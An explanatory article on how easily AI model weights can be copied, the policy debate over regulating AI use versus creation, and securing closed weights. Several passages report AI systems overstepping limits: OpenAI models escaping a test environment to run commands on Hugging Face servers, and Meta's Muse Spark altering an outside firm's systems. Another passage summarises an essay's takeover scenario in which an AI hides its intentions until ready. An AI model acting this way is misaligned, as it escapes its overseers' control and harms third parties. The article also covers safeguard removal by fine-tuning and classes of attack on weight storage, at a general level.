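# Can trained AI models be controlled when their weights are easy to copy?

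## What model weights are and how easily they can be copied

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of computer files made up almost entirely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design, a program to run it and a powerful enough computer can use the model. Producing the weights of a leading model takes weeks or months of calculation in a large data centre, but copying them takes minutes or hours. Once a developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

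People who want the law to limit what AI does draw opposite conclusions from how easily weights can be copied. Some argue that governments cannot contain the creation of models and should regulate how people deploy and use them. Others reply that creating a model, or running one for very many users, takes chips and data centres, which governments can monitor. Much of the disagreement is about what the weights file contains and what someone with a copy can do with it.

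### Weights, training and inference

A model's weights are ordinary numbers. Llama 3 70B, a language model published by the American company Meta, has 70 billion of them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), an explainer for legislators by a machine-learning researcher, prints the first few, beginning 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, −0.0016. The code that uses the weights is under 300 lines long, and almost all of it is multiplication and addition. It turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a list of numbers. It then multiplies those lists by the weights, adds up the results, makes small changes such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats these steps many times. The final output is another list of numbers, which stands for the next token.

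Training is the computation that produces the weights. As Howard describes it, the weights start out random. The developer's computers feed in a stretch of text, do the multiplications, and compare the output with the word that actually came next. They then adjust the weights slightly to bring the output closer to that word, and repeat the process with another stretch. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens of text, according to the report on open models that the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, produced under Executive Order 14110.

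Inference is running the finished model to produce output. It uses the same multiplications as training but omits the final step that corrects the weights, so the weights do not change. Use therefore does not degrade a model, and copies running on a thousand machines all remain identical.

### From the data centre to the user

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a convenient example to follow because it went from hosted product to public download within eleven days in July 2026.

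During training, the developer decides nearly everything, including the data, the design and when to stop. If it rents its machines, the owner of the data centre also has some control, because it can switch them off. The finished weights are then stored on disks that belong to the developer or its cloud company. At this point, control depends on who can open the files, and the developer can still delete them all.

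The developer can then choose to keep the weights and sell hosted access, in which users send inputs over a network and receive outputs but never hold the file. A model offered only this way is a closed-weight model. K3 began with hosted access on 16 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI offered the model through its own apps and through an API (an interface by which other people's software can send requests), and promised the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, Moonshot could monitor requests, turn customers away or take the whole service offline.

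Moonshot then released K3's weights for anyone to download, which made K3 an open-weight model. On 27 July, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already listed K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. They were quick partly because Moonshot had worked with hosting companies before the release to prepare for it.

Deployment means putting a model into operation for users. Each host decides which filters to use, which customers to serve and how much to log. One deployment can also be built on another. Howard gives the example of OpenAI, which served GPT-4o through an API on which other companies built their own products, so several firms each controlled part of what the end user saw.

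Moonshot's remaining control over the companies that host K3 is legal. Willison reports that its licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if the company sells access to models and its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. This may well matter to a large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. But the weights work just as well for someone who ignores the licence, and the NTIA, writing about AI licences in general, observed that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

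The last stage is use, which is what a person or organisation does with the deployed model. A host that runs the model for its customers can see and stop what they do with it. Someone who runs the model at home is their own host, so no company can do this.

### What makes weights portable

Model weights are portable in three ways. They are easy to copy, a copy works without its maker, and nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. The distinction matters because a control may address one of these without affecting the others.

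Plenty of digital things are cheap to copy without being portable in this full sense. Anyone can copy a password in a second, but the owner can change it and the copy is then worthless. Anyone can copy a subscription program, but it may not start until it has reached the seller's server. Weights ordinarily have neither weakness. Inference is arithmetic, and it comes out much the same on any machine with the memory and software for it, with no call to the developer at any point. (Engineers have proposed encrypting weights so that only authorised chips can run them. That would take away the copy's independence and leave copying as cheap as ever.)

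A copy of a model depends little on its maker, as the first days of K3 showed. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, downloaded the files and on 28 July had the model answering requests on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, at $64 an hour. The official instructions do not list the H100, only newer generations of chips.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is training that starts from finished weights instead of random ones, and it needs only a small fraction of the original computation. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that its developer had tuned to follow official positions. Asked about Taiwan, it answered that Taiwan has never been a country. Another group fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03% of the original training time and released the result as Dolphin 2.9.2. Dolphin answered that Taiwan is a sovereign state whose status is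 in dispute, and it described the detention of an estimated million or more Uyghurs, which the original had dismissed as a lie. Many Western readers will consider this an improvement, but Qwen's developer could not prevent it, and the NTIA warned that people with bad intentions can use the same method to remove a model's safeguards and then distribute the altered version.

Developers who publish weights cannot later withdraw access to them, according to the NTIA. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent instead of a platform. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

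This third property is how far the copies have spread, which is a matter of degree. Police who seize the only stolen copy of a closed model have, in principle, recovered it, but they can hardly ever show that it was the only copy.

Arms control developed around materials that, unlike model weights, can't be copied. Whoever gives away a kilogram of enriched uranium no longer has it, and someone must run the centrifuges again to produce another. Inspectors can weigh the uranium and compare the amount with the records, so they can detect a theft by finding a shortage. When someone copies stolen model weights, the owner still has every byte, so there is no shortage to find, and the owner may learn of the theft months later or never.

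AI chips are closer to uranium than to weights in how easily they can be controlled. *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger's commentary on export controls, contrasts weights, which are a file that can travel anywhere, with chips, which officials can count, locate and deny to a buyer. Gretzinger says that training a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands of advanced chips wired together in one place for months, while running a finished model takes far less. The comparison seems right as far as it goes. Gretzinger also writes that no restriction can effectively stop the movement of weights that already exist. That is hard to dispute for the published models the commentary discusses, but it doesn't follow for weights that have never left a developer's storage, which could leave quickly only if someone gained access to them.

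### How large the file is

How quickly depends on size, and there is a simple formula for that:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter here means one weight, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The size of the file therefore depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits the file uses to store each one.

Weights are commonly stored in 16 bits each at first, which allows 65,536 different values. Quantisation stores the same weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, only 16 values are available, so each weight is rounded to one near its original value. In *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, Yvinec and Culliton (2025) of Google compare this to saving a picture with fewer colours. One version of Google's Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, and its weights need 54 GB of memory at 16 bits. At 4 bits they should need 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. Yvinec and Culliton report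 14.1 GB, which is small enough for a single high-end gaming card.

Storing weights as coarser numbers usually lowers a model's quality somewhat. Google's engineers simulated the 4-bit arithmetic during about 5,000 extra steps of training, which cut the loss in quality by 54%, as measured by how well the model predicts text. They evidently considered the remaining loss small enough to release the result.

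*Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies Moonshot AI's K3 files, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format for the weights. By the formula, the weights should take up 1.4 terabytes (TB), or 1,400 GB. The released files are somewhat bigger. Willison gives 1.56 TB, and Hyperstack measured 1,560.94 GB across 96 files.

There are two reasons for the gap. The 4-bit format stores an extra 8-bit scaling number for every block of 32 weights, so each weight takes up an average of 4.25 bits, which alone brings the total to about 1.49 TB. Moonshot also did not quantise the whole model. *Kimi K3*, SemiAnalysis' technical profile of the model, lists the parts that stay at higher precision, including the attention layers (which relate the words of a text to one another) and the component that processes images.

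The formula's 1.4 TB is 11.2 trillion bits. A good office or home fibre line can carry 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or 1 Gbit/s. At that speed, the copy takes 11,200 seconds, or a little over three hours. At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed in a data centre, it takes about 19 minutes. The table gives the times for the actual file sizes and adds two Qwen models, whose sizes come from *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026).

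| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | Actual size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 (most weights) | 1,400 GB | 1,561 GB | 3 h 28 min | 21 min |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 16 | 794 GB | 807 GB | 1 h 48 min | 11 min |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 55.6 GB | 7 min | 44 s |
| Qwen3.6-27B, quantised | 27 billion | 4 (most weights) | 13.5 GB | 16.8 GB | 2 min | 13 s |

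These best-case times assume that the line runs at its full rate throughout. A busy server or a shared connection can make copying take much longer.

A model's file size depends about as much on precision, the number of bits used to store each weight, as on the number of weights. Qwen3.5-397B has a seventh as many parameters as K3, but its file is more than half as large because it uses 16 bits for each. Moonshot has already done most of the compression on K3, which would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits. That leaves less room to shrink it further than a 16-bit model has.

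K3 is also at the top of the size range for open-weight models. The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. Models may well keep growing, but that does little to prevent copying. K3 fits on a pocket-sized 2 TB drive, and doubling its parameters would lengthen the download from an afternoon to most of a working day.

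### The LLaMA leak

The best-known case of weights leaving their developer's control dates from early 2023, when models were far smaller. That February, Meta released LLaMA, the forerunner of the Llama 3 model whose weights Howard printed. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Meta gave the model and its weights only to selected researchers, whom it said it would approve case by case.

The arrangement lasted about a week. On a Friday in early March, someone posted a download link for the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Several BitTorrent copies soon appeared, and someone filed a request on Meta's own code page asking the company to add a link to one. A Meta spokesperson said the company aimed to share such models with researchers to help evaluate them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology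 firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, and 4chan users were already claiming to run it on their own machines.

Meta chose who received the file but had no technical control over what they did with it. Every approved researcher held a complete working copy, so one careless recipient was enough to expose the model, and each approval added another person who could. Howard later made the general point that, because weights are numbers and code is plain text, there is no technical way to limit a release to a chosen group.

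The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence about closed-weight models, because Meta had already sent the weights to people outside the company, whose computers it did not control. A developer that offers only hosted access does not send the weights to customers, so a thief has to break into its storage or get help from an insider, which is quite possibly harder.

### Having a copy and running it

How much a person can do with a copy of the weights also depends on their hardware. Storing the weights takes only a disk, but running them at a reasonable speed takes enough fast memory to hold them and enough processors to repeat the multiplications for every token and every user.

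This is not much of an obstacle for a small model. Willison ran the quantised Qwen3.6-27B on his own computer at about 25 tokens a second, and it took just under three minutes to write the code for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. That is usable for one person with some patience, but serving a hundred thousand people would require a great many such machines, or much better ones.

Someone who can store all of Kimi K3 on a 2 TB drive may still have to rent machines to run it at a useful speed, even for a single user. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Hyperstack ran it on 32, but few people have even that many. In a 2024 discussion of takedown requests and other legal means of limiting the spread of weights, the NTIA said that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres than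 small or little-used ones.

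## The argument for regulating use instead of creation

The argument for leaving the creation of AI models alone, and regulating what people do with them, has four premises:

1. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.
2. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights or a thief has leaked them.
3. No single state can stop people in other countries from making or publishing models.
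4. Harm happens when someone uses a model, and at that point there are identifiable people and companies under the law.

The conclusion is that the law should regulate deployment and use instead of creation. The premises about copying, recall and other countries imply that controls on creation will fail, and the premise about use implies that controls on use would work better. The argument could be wrong if controls on creation work better than these premises imply, or if controls on use work worse.

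### Versions of the argument

An early version of this argument responded to the European Union's attempt to write rules for general-purpose models. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) complained that the EU had concentrated on this one type of model and neglected how companies deploy high-risk ones.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) cited Engler and developed the argument much further. It responded to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for developing them. Howard argued that under such rules, everyone who cares about power or money would want the full model instead of a restricted service. Some would get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft, and could then share them with friends for free. A large company or a government could train its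 own model for about $100 million, by Howard's estimate. He concluded that licensing would keep the full model from ordinary people but leave it with states, big companies and thieves.

Howard claims that controls on development won't work and that they would concentrate power dangerously. These claims are consistent if the controls restrict only the people who obey them.

Howard wanted rules for high-risk applications instead of licensing. In an April 2024 statement, which Willison (2024) reposted, he listed healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He also wanted operators to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments to harden that infrastructure. He wrote that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

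Howard's 2024 explainer for legislators applied the same idea to SB 1047, a California bill on large models. He proposed that the bill cover deployed systems but not the release of weights. A company can test how a finished system behaves, add human oversight and appeals, and monitor its inputs and outputs, but it cannot build equivalent safeguards into a file of weights, because whoever downloads the file can change it.

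The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They criticise nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or a ban on open weights. They argue that the technical knowledge is already widespread, the price of training is insignificant to a state, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

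Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can make a model safe against misuse. In their example, an attacker uses AI to gather personal details from social media, choose a target at a company and write a convincing email. Each task is harmless on its own. The model that writes the email lacks the context to distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the email arrives, in spam filters, browsers and staff training.

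Some laws already regulate use instead of creation. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out that the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews does not target the companies whose models could write them. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compares models to hammers: the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but has no special rules for how hammers are made. The firm invests in technology start-ups, and rules on development would burden them. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published the argument in February 2026 as *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

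### Copying, recall and foreign developers

The claim about copying is true of any weights that someone can open. Kimi K3, for example, takes at most a few hours to download. But if nobody outside the developer can open the weights, easy copying is if anything a reason to guard them better rather than give up on controlling them. The claim about recall is equally true, but it applies only to weights that have already got out.

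The claim about other countries is harder to assess. In 2023, Howard supported it partly by suggesting that volunteers around the world could train models by pooling their gaming computers, as they had done for the protein-research project Folding@home. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the most advanced systems as costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and puts the number of American firms that make them at only five to ten. Those costs are far above Howard's figure of $100 million, and even further beyond the resources of hobbyists with graphics cards.

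The cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls over time, while the cost of building the most capable model has risen. So a state probably can't permanently block a capability, but only a few companies will have it for a while. Later sections examine the evidence on how long that period lasts and whether controlling chips can extend it.

Even if no state can stop foreign developers, it can still regulate its own. That may be well worth doing if the most capable models come from companies on its territory. The premise implies only that one country's law will not be enough.

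### Harm before anyone deploys the model

Howard argued in 2023 that harm arises when someone uses a model, partly because a model is a list of numbers that does nothing until it is run. He concluded that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity.

Several incidents in 2026 make this argument hard to accept as stated. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's internal systems during a test that a contractor had misconfigured. In both cases the harm came from testing rather than from a customer's request.

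Howard's 2024 explainer partly answers this objection by counting internal deployment as deployment, including when a developer connects a half-trained model to outside systems to evaluate it. Under that definition, the OpenAI and Meta incidents were harms of use, and a law on deployment would cover them. But to enforce such a law, a regulator would need to know what a developer is doing inside its own laboratory before it has released anything. A law enforced that way would look much like the regulation of creation that Howard wanted to avoid.

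Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a related problem makes it unreasonable to place the duty on users. A model's tendency to deceive people, if it acquires one, probably arises in training, and users can't easily detect it and may be its victims. A witness told Canada's Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so a regulator who addresses uses one at a time can't keep up with the more extreme risks.

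Another weakness in the argument is that the point of use may not be the best place to prevent harm, even when the harm happens there. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal and strongly favours open weights, makes a comparison with cars in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The law acts at each of these points before a crash because someone there could have prevented it. It doesn't treat hammers this way, presumably because a hammer maker could do little to prevent harm. Whether a model is more like a hammer or a car depends on how much its developer can do about the harm, which varies with the type of harm.

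### Publication as the last chance to intervene

The premises about copying and recall also support the opposite conclusion. If nobody can withdraw a published model, any control that depends on the developer has to come before publication. Buytaert supports open weights but calls this the strongest argument for restricting a release.

He responds that restriction should be allowed but rare. A government should block publication only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting the download to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. The second condition depends on the claim about foreign developers, since banning one model achieves little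 if people can easily download an equally capable one from abroad.

A different reply is that testing before release is inadequate. According to an article in Fortune (2026), a regulator who certified a system in advance would have to foresee every tool it might use and every setting it might operate in, including tools that do not exist yet. The article proposes continuous evaluation in the real world instead. This is sensible for a hosted model, whose operator can act on what the evaluation finds. It doesn't help much for a published model, because if an evaluation finds a serious danger six months after release, other people already have copies. A test before publication can also be useful without covering every tool and setting, since finding one sufficiently dangerous capability is reason enough not to publish.

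Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), grades interventions by how far they act on anticipated harm, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. Voluntary evaluation before deployment ranks low on that scale, while licensing every release would rank high. They accept that voluntary evaluation could give defenders time to prepare. They expect demands for control to escalate as models improve, and they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

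Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions provide a few months' delay at most, and that a single advance in lowering the cost of training could eliminate even that. Someone who favours restrictions can accept this estimate and still think the delay is worthwhile if defenders will use the time.

### Punishment after the fact

Howard says most regulation works through liability, meaning that a person who does something bad with a tool gets into trouble and the toolmaker generally doesn't. Liability deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. It also compensates victims if the offender can pay and the victims survive. Fraud often meets these conditions, but a deliberately released epidemic would meet none of them, except that police might eventually find whoever released it.

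Waiting can still make political sense. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argued that the public hates to prepare for disasters and overreacts after a small one, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that would give no small warning first. The post counts takeover by a superintelligent AI as one of these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. It expects hacking to give enough warning that a government would act long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is an intermediate case. The median death toll in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI would presumably double an attacker's effectiveness before multiplying it by a thousand, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small. But the post acknowledges that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no attempt between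 those two stages to serve as a warning.

The post doesn't address a bigger problem. It predicts that the government will "ban everything" after the first deaths, but by then the model that helped cause them will already be on thousands of disks. A ban could stop the next model and limit hosting, but it couldn't withdraw the dangerous one. Waiting for a warning is therefore safest when the model behind the warning is itself only modestly dangerous.

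### A firm that screens job applicants

The argument is strongest in ordinary commercial cases. Suppose a firm uses a model to reject job applicants, and the model marks down women. The firm is easy to identify and has a duty not to discriminate. It also decides whether a person reviews the rejections and whether applicants can appeal. All of this is true whether the firm downloaded the weights or pays for hosted access. Licensing the model's developer would do little, since the developer can't foresee every firm's hiring process. Applicants who never hear back don't know that a model rejected them, so requiring firms to disclose their use of models would help.

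Use-based law has trouble even here, though. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments and risk management plans for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a literal reading might cover an employer who advertises a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. It might even cover one who asks a language model to help draft the job description. They conclude that use-based law can be more burdensome than rules for developers because it reaches far more people.

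Many use-based proposals sort AI applications into tiers of risk, with hiring near the top. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize this approach. One firm may let software make hiring decisions while another uses it to read scanned application forms. The risks differ more between those two tasks than between hiring and most other fields. A law that attached its duties only to the decision to reject someone would avoid much of this problem.

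### A criminal with a downloaded model

The premise that users are identifiable is weakest for people who run models on their own computers. Willison's home machine could run a 27-billion-parameter model, and if someone does the same with criminal intent, no host can log or refuse their requests. The title of Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes the models such a person can get. Removing the safeguards from some open models takes only minutes, according to MacCarthy. He reports that when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked one altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, adding that he wanted to start a pandemic, the model answered.

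Everything this criminal might go on to do is already illegal. But Howard concedes in his 2024 explainer that regulating use can only define what is legal and can't control what people do, because anyone can strip the safeguards out of open software.

The best reply is to use defences that don't depend on knowing who the user is. A spam filter can stop a fraudulent email without anyone knowing who sent it or whether a model wrote it. Someone who wants to make a pathogen must still get materials and equipment and have the skill to use them, so Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures also work against criminals who don't use AI. They are regulation of use only in a loose sense, because they apply mostly to laboratories and software companies that may have nothing to do with the model.

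Regulating use works better against crimes that require something hard to get, such as the physical ingredients of biological weapons. A cyberattack needs a computer and a poorly protected target, and both are common.

### The comparison with gun bans

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment. He replies to the objection that only bad actors would then have them by saying that opponents of gun control make the same argument about guns, and that governments have banned guns anyway "to the great improvement of public safety". He also argues that criminals would have to find the weights on a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and that both are subject to US law.

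*The Authoritarian Mind*, published on the gun-rights site Shooting News Weekly, draws the opposite lesson from the same comparison, arguing that bans on AI will fail as bans on guns do. Instead of bans, it proposes measures such as prohibiting AI from controlling power plants, refineries and most dangerous chemicals, which is nearly the same as Howard's version of regulating use.

The comparison with guns fails because police reduce the supply of guns by seizing them, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it. MacCarthy is also too confident that criminals need the big platforms, given that Mistral AI published Mixtral over BitTorrent. He also mentions bans on child abuse images and copyright infringement, which are closer parallels because they too concern files. Those bans have not eliminated the files, but they have pushed them off the most convenient sites.

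That may be enough for some purposes. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, makes a more modest argument for friction. Handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but shops don't put them beside the sweets, because a delay between a violent impulse and the means to act on it prevents some harm. By the same reasoning, it matters what the most popular models refuse to do, even if a determined person can find one that refuses nothing. A ban would likewise deter impulsive people and most companies. MacCarthy grants that a ban can't easily reach offshore facilities, and proposes cooperating with other governments, above all China's, to deal with those.

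### A hostile state's agency

Domestic laws on use will not bind a foreign intelligence service that wants a model to help it break into power companies. The service can download an open model, steal a closed one or have its own laboratories train one, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that states can match the leading models within months. Controlling creation looks easy to evade in this case, as the argument says, but regulating use offers no protection against such a service.

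The remaining argument on this side is about resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone, including attackers, could download them for free. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Stout makes a similar case for open-weight models. He argues that $200-a-month subscriptions can't protect billions of devices, but free models that run locally might. He notes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the automated security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

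The historical evidence is encouraging, but defences caught up only after a period of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines early in the internet's history. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as today's weak points. A free model is of limited use to a hospital with no staff to act on what the model finds.

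Howard goes further and argues that open models make society safer in the way open-source software does, because many people can inspect them and find faults. Lawfare points out, however, that open models are much less open than open-source software. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* replies that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse and less about bugs. A community can publish a fix, but a hostile agency will not install an update that makes its copy less useful.

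Resilience also costs money and takes coordination, which Kapoor and Narayanan say is why governments have neglected it. They note that legislators must find the funds, several agencies must cooperate, and thousands of organisations must act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This explanation is fair, but it weakens their case somewhat, because a policy that governments have repeatedly failed to carry out is not obviously more practical than the restrictions Kapoor and Narayanan call infeasible.

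### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law regulate neither models nor uses in the first instance, but the companies that build the most advanced systems. In their sample wording, a firm falls under the law if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. By July 2026, according to Stout, he worked for OpenAI, which such a law would presumably cover.)

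They prefer this to a trigger based on the model itself, such as the one in SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed that bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Companies change more slowly than their products, and an annual budget is easier to check than a count of operations.

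American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't change once it has left the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Some of the dangers they have in mind come from how a company is run rather than from any single model. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. Regulators could require anything from regular disclosure, which Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse in some form, to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo, on which they take no position.

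This kind of law can work even if weights are easy to copy, because regulators have to find a company with staff and bank accounts instead of a file. It would also cover what developers such as OpenAI and Meta do during testing. A firm might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience treating related companies as one.

A spending trigger shares a weakness with the compute threshold, though. A developer that finds a cheaper way to reach the same capabilities, or releases a model with slightly older ones, may never spend $1 billion in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leaders, regulating the leading firms will not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer. They mention strict rules on using and even possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal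 liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states. For that situation, they are most confident in recommending heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

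## Keeping closed weights from being stolen or exported

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law supervise developers as organisations. Such a law could require developers to guard their weights. The other controls on a closed-weight model depend on keeping the weights secure, because they don't restrict someone who already has a copy. Security measures stop people from stealing the weights, and export licences restrict which foreign recipients a developer may send them to.

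### How someone could steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for it, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. Some of the attacks are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribing staff, getting a spy hired, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions or breaking in with weapons. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

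A developer has to defend against all of these at once. Strong encryption on the main copy of the weights doesn't protect a second copy on a badly secured server, and good network security won't stop a bribed employee from leaking them.

RAND concentrated on the weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly everything that makes a model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, but many employees know the architecture, and an engineer can memorise it. The weights are easier to guard than the architecture because they can take up terabytes and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Staff and customers can send their work to a program that runs the model and returns only the results.

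### Five classes of attack and five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the attackers' resources and skill. For each class, it defines the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system needs to withstand such attacks. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
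|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multi-factor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
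| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a network with no outside connection, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only their handful of top-priority operations. A developer that interests a hostile state will therefore not necessarily face that state's best effort, though the developer with the world's most capable model is an obvious candidate.

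None of the levels guarantees that the weights are safe. An SL3 system will "likely" stop the attackers in its class, and for an SL5 system someone could only plausibly claim that it stops most of those in its class. Moving from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal in practice because SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level. At SL4, the developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, and may have to change how its data centres are set up.

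SL5 was out of reach in 2024. RAND judged that the products then on sale could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably take help from national security agencies. SL5 also requires the developer to put security ahead of keeping the service running. For example, staff could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

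The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of employees who can access the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. The upper levels are therefore more of an informed guess than an engineering standard. They are still useful because people can ask a developer that calls its security "strong" which attackers it has in mind.

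### Limiting how fast data can leave

A thief who has broken into a developer's network still has to get the weights out. Sending out a very large file takes time and produces a lot of traffic, which gives the developer a chance to notice. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a May 2025 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes limits on how fast data can leave its internal systems. If someone starts sending out an unusual amount, security systems can block the traffic before much of the file has gone.

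A simple calculation shows how much difference a limit could make:

days needed = size of file ÷ amount allowed out per day

The formula gives a size of 1.4 TB for Kimi K3. With a cap of 10 GB a day, a thief would need 1,400 ÷ 10 = 140 days to steal a file that size. The thief would have to go unnoticed for more than four months instead of an afternoon, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

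A thief who can run programs inside the network could get around such a cap by quantising the weights before sending them. This would cut a 16-bit model to about a quarter of its size and the transfer time from 140 days to 35. The thief might also use several connections at once or walk out with a disk. So the cap has to cover every connection through which the weights could leave, and the developer also needs physical security.

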